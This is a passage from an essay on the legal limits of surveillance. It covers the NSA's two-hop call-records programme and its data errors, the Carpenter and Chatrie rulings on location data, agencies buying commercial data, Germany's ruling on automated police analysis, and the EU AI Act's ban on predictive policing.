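In the kite network, for example, if Jane is the seed, two hops should bring in Ike and Heather. If one faulty record showed Jane calling Diane instead of Ike, the NSA would collect the records of Diane and her six contacts. The law would not allow the NSA to have those records, because all seven people are at least three hops from Jane. The NSA would also miss Ike and Heather, whose records it was entitled to look at.

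The faulty records were a fraction of 1% of the more than 1.1 billion collected from 2016 to 2018. Some of them had supported four applications to the FISA court, and the NSA had to withdraw an intelligence report based on information it collected as a result of those applications. By May 2018 it had learned that neither it nor the companies could identify every faulty record, so it deleted everything the programme had collected, apart from records already used in intelligence reports. Later that year it found more errors. It let its last order expire in early 2019, deleted the data again and began to dismantle the system.

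### What the law did and what bad data did

The programme cost about $100 million and contributed to 15 intelligence reports in four years. The FBI already had the information in 11 of them and had obtained the information in another two by other legal means. Only two gave the FBI new information. After one, agents vetted a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew about, and led the FBI to open an investigation. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes that investigation as the programme's only significant one.

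The NSA told PCLOB that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a programme of this length and cost. It also said that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network, because people also communicate in other ways. Two-hop chaining therefore produced far too many names and missed contacts who used, for example, an encrypted app.

The NSA said it stopped the programme because of low intelligence value, cost, and problems with compliance and data accuracy. None of these reasons was a legal ban, and Chicago's police also closed their risk model without one. FCW reported that the Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the NSA's power permanently after the suspension. Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

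But the law did help make bad data a reason to stop the programme. The bulk programme collected everyone's records, so a wrong number could mislead an analyst but didn't change what the NSA collected. Under the 2015 law, a wrong number could lead the agency to collect records it had no right to hold. It then had to notify the court, and it chose to read its powers narrowly whenever their scope was in doubt. The law also set an expiry date for the power and required the government to report the number of approved applications to Congress every year, so a programme that achieved little could not continue unnoticed.

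The FBI can still map a suspect's contacts by using a grand jury subpoena to get the records of one phone number, then seeking further orders for the numbers that look important. This is also contact chaining, but agents have to justify each step, so they have a reason to leave out numbers that many unrelated people call, such as a pharmacy's.

While the NSA waited for the FISA court to approve a seed, its analysts could chain through records collected under other powers, including Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most spying abroad. NSA rules allowed them to use Americans' phone numbers and e-mail addresses in these searches.

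Another of those powers is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American companies must hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Between late 2015 and 2019, the NSA issued 12,474 reports concerning Americans that drew on Section 702, compared with the 15 from the two-hop programme.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after attempts to extend it temporarily failed with opposition from both parties, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continued because the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March, which remains valid despite the lapse. Congress is still arguing over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

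The continued collection is lawful. The NSA gave up the two-hop programme in 2019 while it still had the legal power to run it, whereas in November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies were asking Congress to restore a power that had lapsed. This contrast suggests that an agency's own view of a programme's value can matter as much as the programme's legal basis.

### Location records and the courts

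The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", the Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that police do not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials, because the caller has already revealed them to the phone company.

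In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to 127 days of location records from a mobile phone company. It reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere, so the records reveal visits to homes, doctors and political offices. The records also let police look back at the past movements of people they did not suspect at the time.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to short periods. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during one hour. They then asked for more data on some of those phones, and finally for three users' names, including Okello Chatrie's.

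The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. An appeals panel had agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three. It held that a short search is still a search, and pointed out that police can choose the most revealing hours, such as those of a political meeting. It also held that someone who uses an ordinary phone service isn't sharing data in the usual sense of wanting another person to see it.

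The court in *Chatrie* did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes two standards that lower courts might require. If police needed good reason to suspect everyone inside the geofence, most geofence warrants would be impossible. If they only had to show that everyone inside was a suspect or a witness, they could use a crime at a protest to identify the whole crowd.

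The ruling came too late to make much difference for Google's data. The company received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, it moved the location records from its own servers to users' phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

Courts have been stricter about some similar searches. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of warrants for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a mobile mast, according to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* page.

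None of this protects records of who calls whom, the data that contact chaining needs most. In *Carpenter*, the court said it was leaving *Smith* in place, and in *Chatrie* it again contrasted location data with phone numbers. The constitution therefore protects data about where a phone has been better than data about whom its owner calls. PCLOB concluded that even the bulk programme had been constitutional under these precedents. Only ordinary legislation barred it, and Congress can change that by majority vote.

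### Buying instead of asking

Apps collect location data for advertising, and data brokers sell it. Federal agencies argue that they don't need a warrant to buy what anyone else can buy. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

Intelligence agencies buy data too. CBS News' *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data* describes an official report warning that commercial data can reveal people's private behaviour and social connections. Such data could therefore be used to map people's ties as well as their locations.

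*Chatrie* did not address government purchases of data. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that its reasoning should cover them, because if using an app doesn't forfeit a person's privacy, it shouldn't matter whether the government pays the company for the data or orders it to hand the data over. A defender of the purchases could answer that the Fourth Amendment limits what the government can compel, and that a broker sells willingly. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement argues instead that the data it buys is tied to advertising codes, not phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose reject this because buyers can work out whose code it is.

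Courts may not settle the question for years. The *Chatrie* case began with a 2019 warrant and is still not over. Someone whose data the government has bought in secret has no reason to sue. Don Bell of The Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress needs to ban the government from buying data without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would do so, but it has not become law.

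Other rules have made some of this data harder to sell or buy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed the federal communications regulator, by eight votes to one, in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations (Techdirt's *location data* page). In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Since August 2026, data brokers registered in California have had to act on deletion requests, which residents can send to all of them at once. State laws don't bind the FBI, though, and deletion requests protect only the people who make them.

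Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that commercial language models turn purchased data into a powerful surveillance tool that the Pentagon could use against Americans. When an agency buys more records than its analysts can read, the records become more useful if software can read them. American courts have mostly asked how the government obtained its data, and easier analysis doesn't change that question.

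### Germany's limits on analysis

German judges have treated automated data analysis as an intrusion in itself. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let police run such analysis on personal data they already held. Hesse's police were using software, made by the American company Palantir, that can link people, places and objects across separate databases. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled both provisions unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

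The court reasoned that combining old records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains, as Healy's combined membership lists did for Paul Revere. How serious the intrusion is depends on which data the police use and what the software can do with it. Legislators can therefore allow analysis more freely if they tightly restrict the data and the methods. Otherwise, they must limit it to cases with an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. Hesse and Hamburg had neither tightly restricted the data and methods nor limited analysis to such cases.

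The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which police there had not yet used. It gave Hesse until September 30, 2023 to change its own, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023). The court did not ban the software itself, and Hesse kept it after amending the law that summer.

Other states used the decision as a guide to writing valid laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said the court had allowed automated analysis in principle and that Bavaria would write a legal basis for its own system, Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported. Bavaria passed that law in 2024 and began using the system. Baden-Württemberg approved a similar law in 2025. Campaigners have challenged Bavaria's law in the same court.

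The ruling did not stop police from linking their databases. It may have stopped them from searching everybody's records without a specific danger, but that depends on whether officers follow the new conditions. The conditions are in the statute, but outsiders can't easily see how officers apply them.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

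The ban's reach depends on the word "solely". The later versions of Chicago's risk score, which used age and arrest history to predict involvement in shootings, seem to be what the ban is meant to prevent. But a police force could add an officer's judgement or local intelligence and argue that its prediction no longer relied solely on the score. The ban also covers only predictions of who will offend, so a list like Chicago's first, which predicted who would be killed, might be legal in Europe until detectives began to search it for suspects.

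It is harder to tell how the law treats association scoring. A joint arrest might count as a fact linked to a crime, but having a cousin in prison should not. The law may not cover simple rules at all, because its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The Xinjiang app's "if a, then b" instructions could fall outside the law for that reason, however much harm they do, and so might a list of everyone within two hops of a suspect.

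The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. EU governments insisted on keeping control of national security. A European equivalent of SKYNET or Lavender would therefore fall outside the act, although human rights law and national constitutions would still apply. The exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is used, so a police force that borrowed an intelligence agency's system to fight ordinary crime would have to obey the ban.

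National authorities enforce the rules, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing those authorities. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its police can be fined. The ban has been in force for less than two years, so its effect is still easier to judge from its wording than from its record.

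### Why these barriers need courts and disclosure

People can challenge surveillance only if they can find out about it. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case against Section 702 because the plaintiffs had only a "highly speculative fear" that the government would collect their communications. Four months later, Snowden's leak included an order for all of one phone company's call records. As a customer of that company, the American Civil Liberties Union no longer had to speculate, and it brought the case that led to the 2015 ruling.

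The two-hop programme would have been much harder to challenge because nobody outside the government knew whose records it held. PCLOB thought a constitutional case would probably have been possible only if prosecutors had used the programme's evidence against someone. Most of what the public knows about the programme's errors comes from PCLOB's report, which disclosed some of the facts for the first time.

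Governments can weaken this kind of oversight without changing surveillance law. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, two of whom, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, had worked on the call-records report. The dismissals left the board without the quorum it needs to open new investigations.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence still publishes annual surveillance statistics, and did so in April 2026 (ODNI (2026)). In September it released its first report on the data that intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026) complains in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable, and wants Congress to require them to.

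Courts depend less on leaks when they can review a law before anyone proves harm. Germany's judges struck down Hamburg's provision although police had never used it. Even in Germany, somebody has to notice when officials break the rules. Investigators in Mainz obtained check-in data that was legally off limits, and the data protection commissioner could act only once the case became known.

Outsiders have learned a great deal about Xinjiang's surveillance system from leaked files and a copied app, but a person flagged because of a sister's phone call has no independent court in which to challenge it. Foreign governments can make such a system more expensive. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and eight Chinese technology companies, which may delay equipment purchases but doesn't free anyone in detention.

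A legal safeguard can also disappear from the software, as the warrant requirement did from Mali's surveillance platform. The effect depends on whether a judge could discover the loss and act on it.

Taiwan under martial law had courts, written verdicts and rules about evidence, but its military tribunals worked for the government that was hunting communists. No independent judge could overrule their death sentences. The foundation that reviewed the files began work about half a century after the first arrests.
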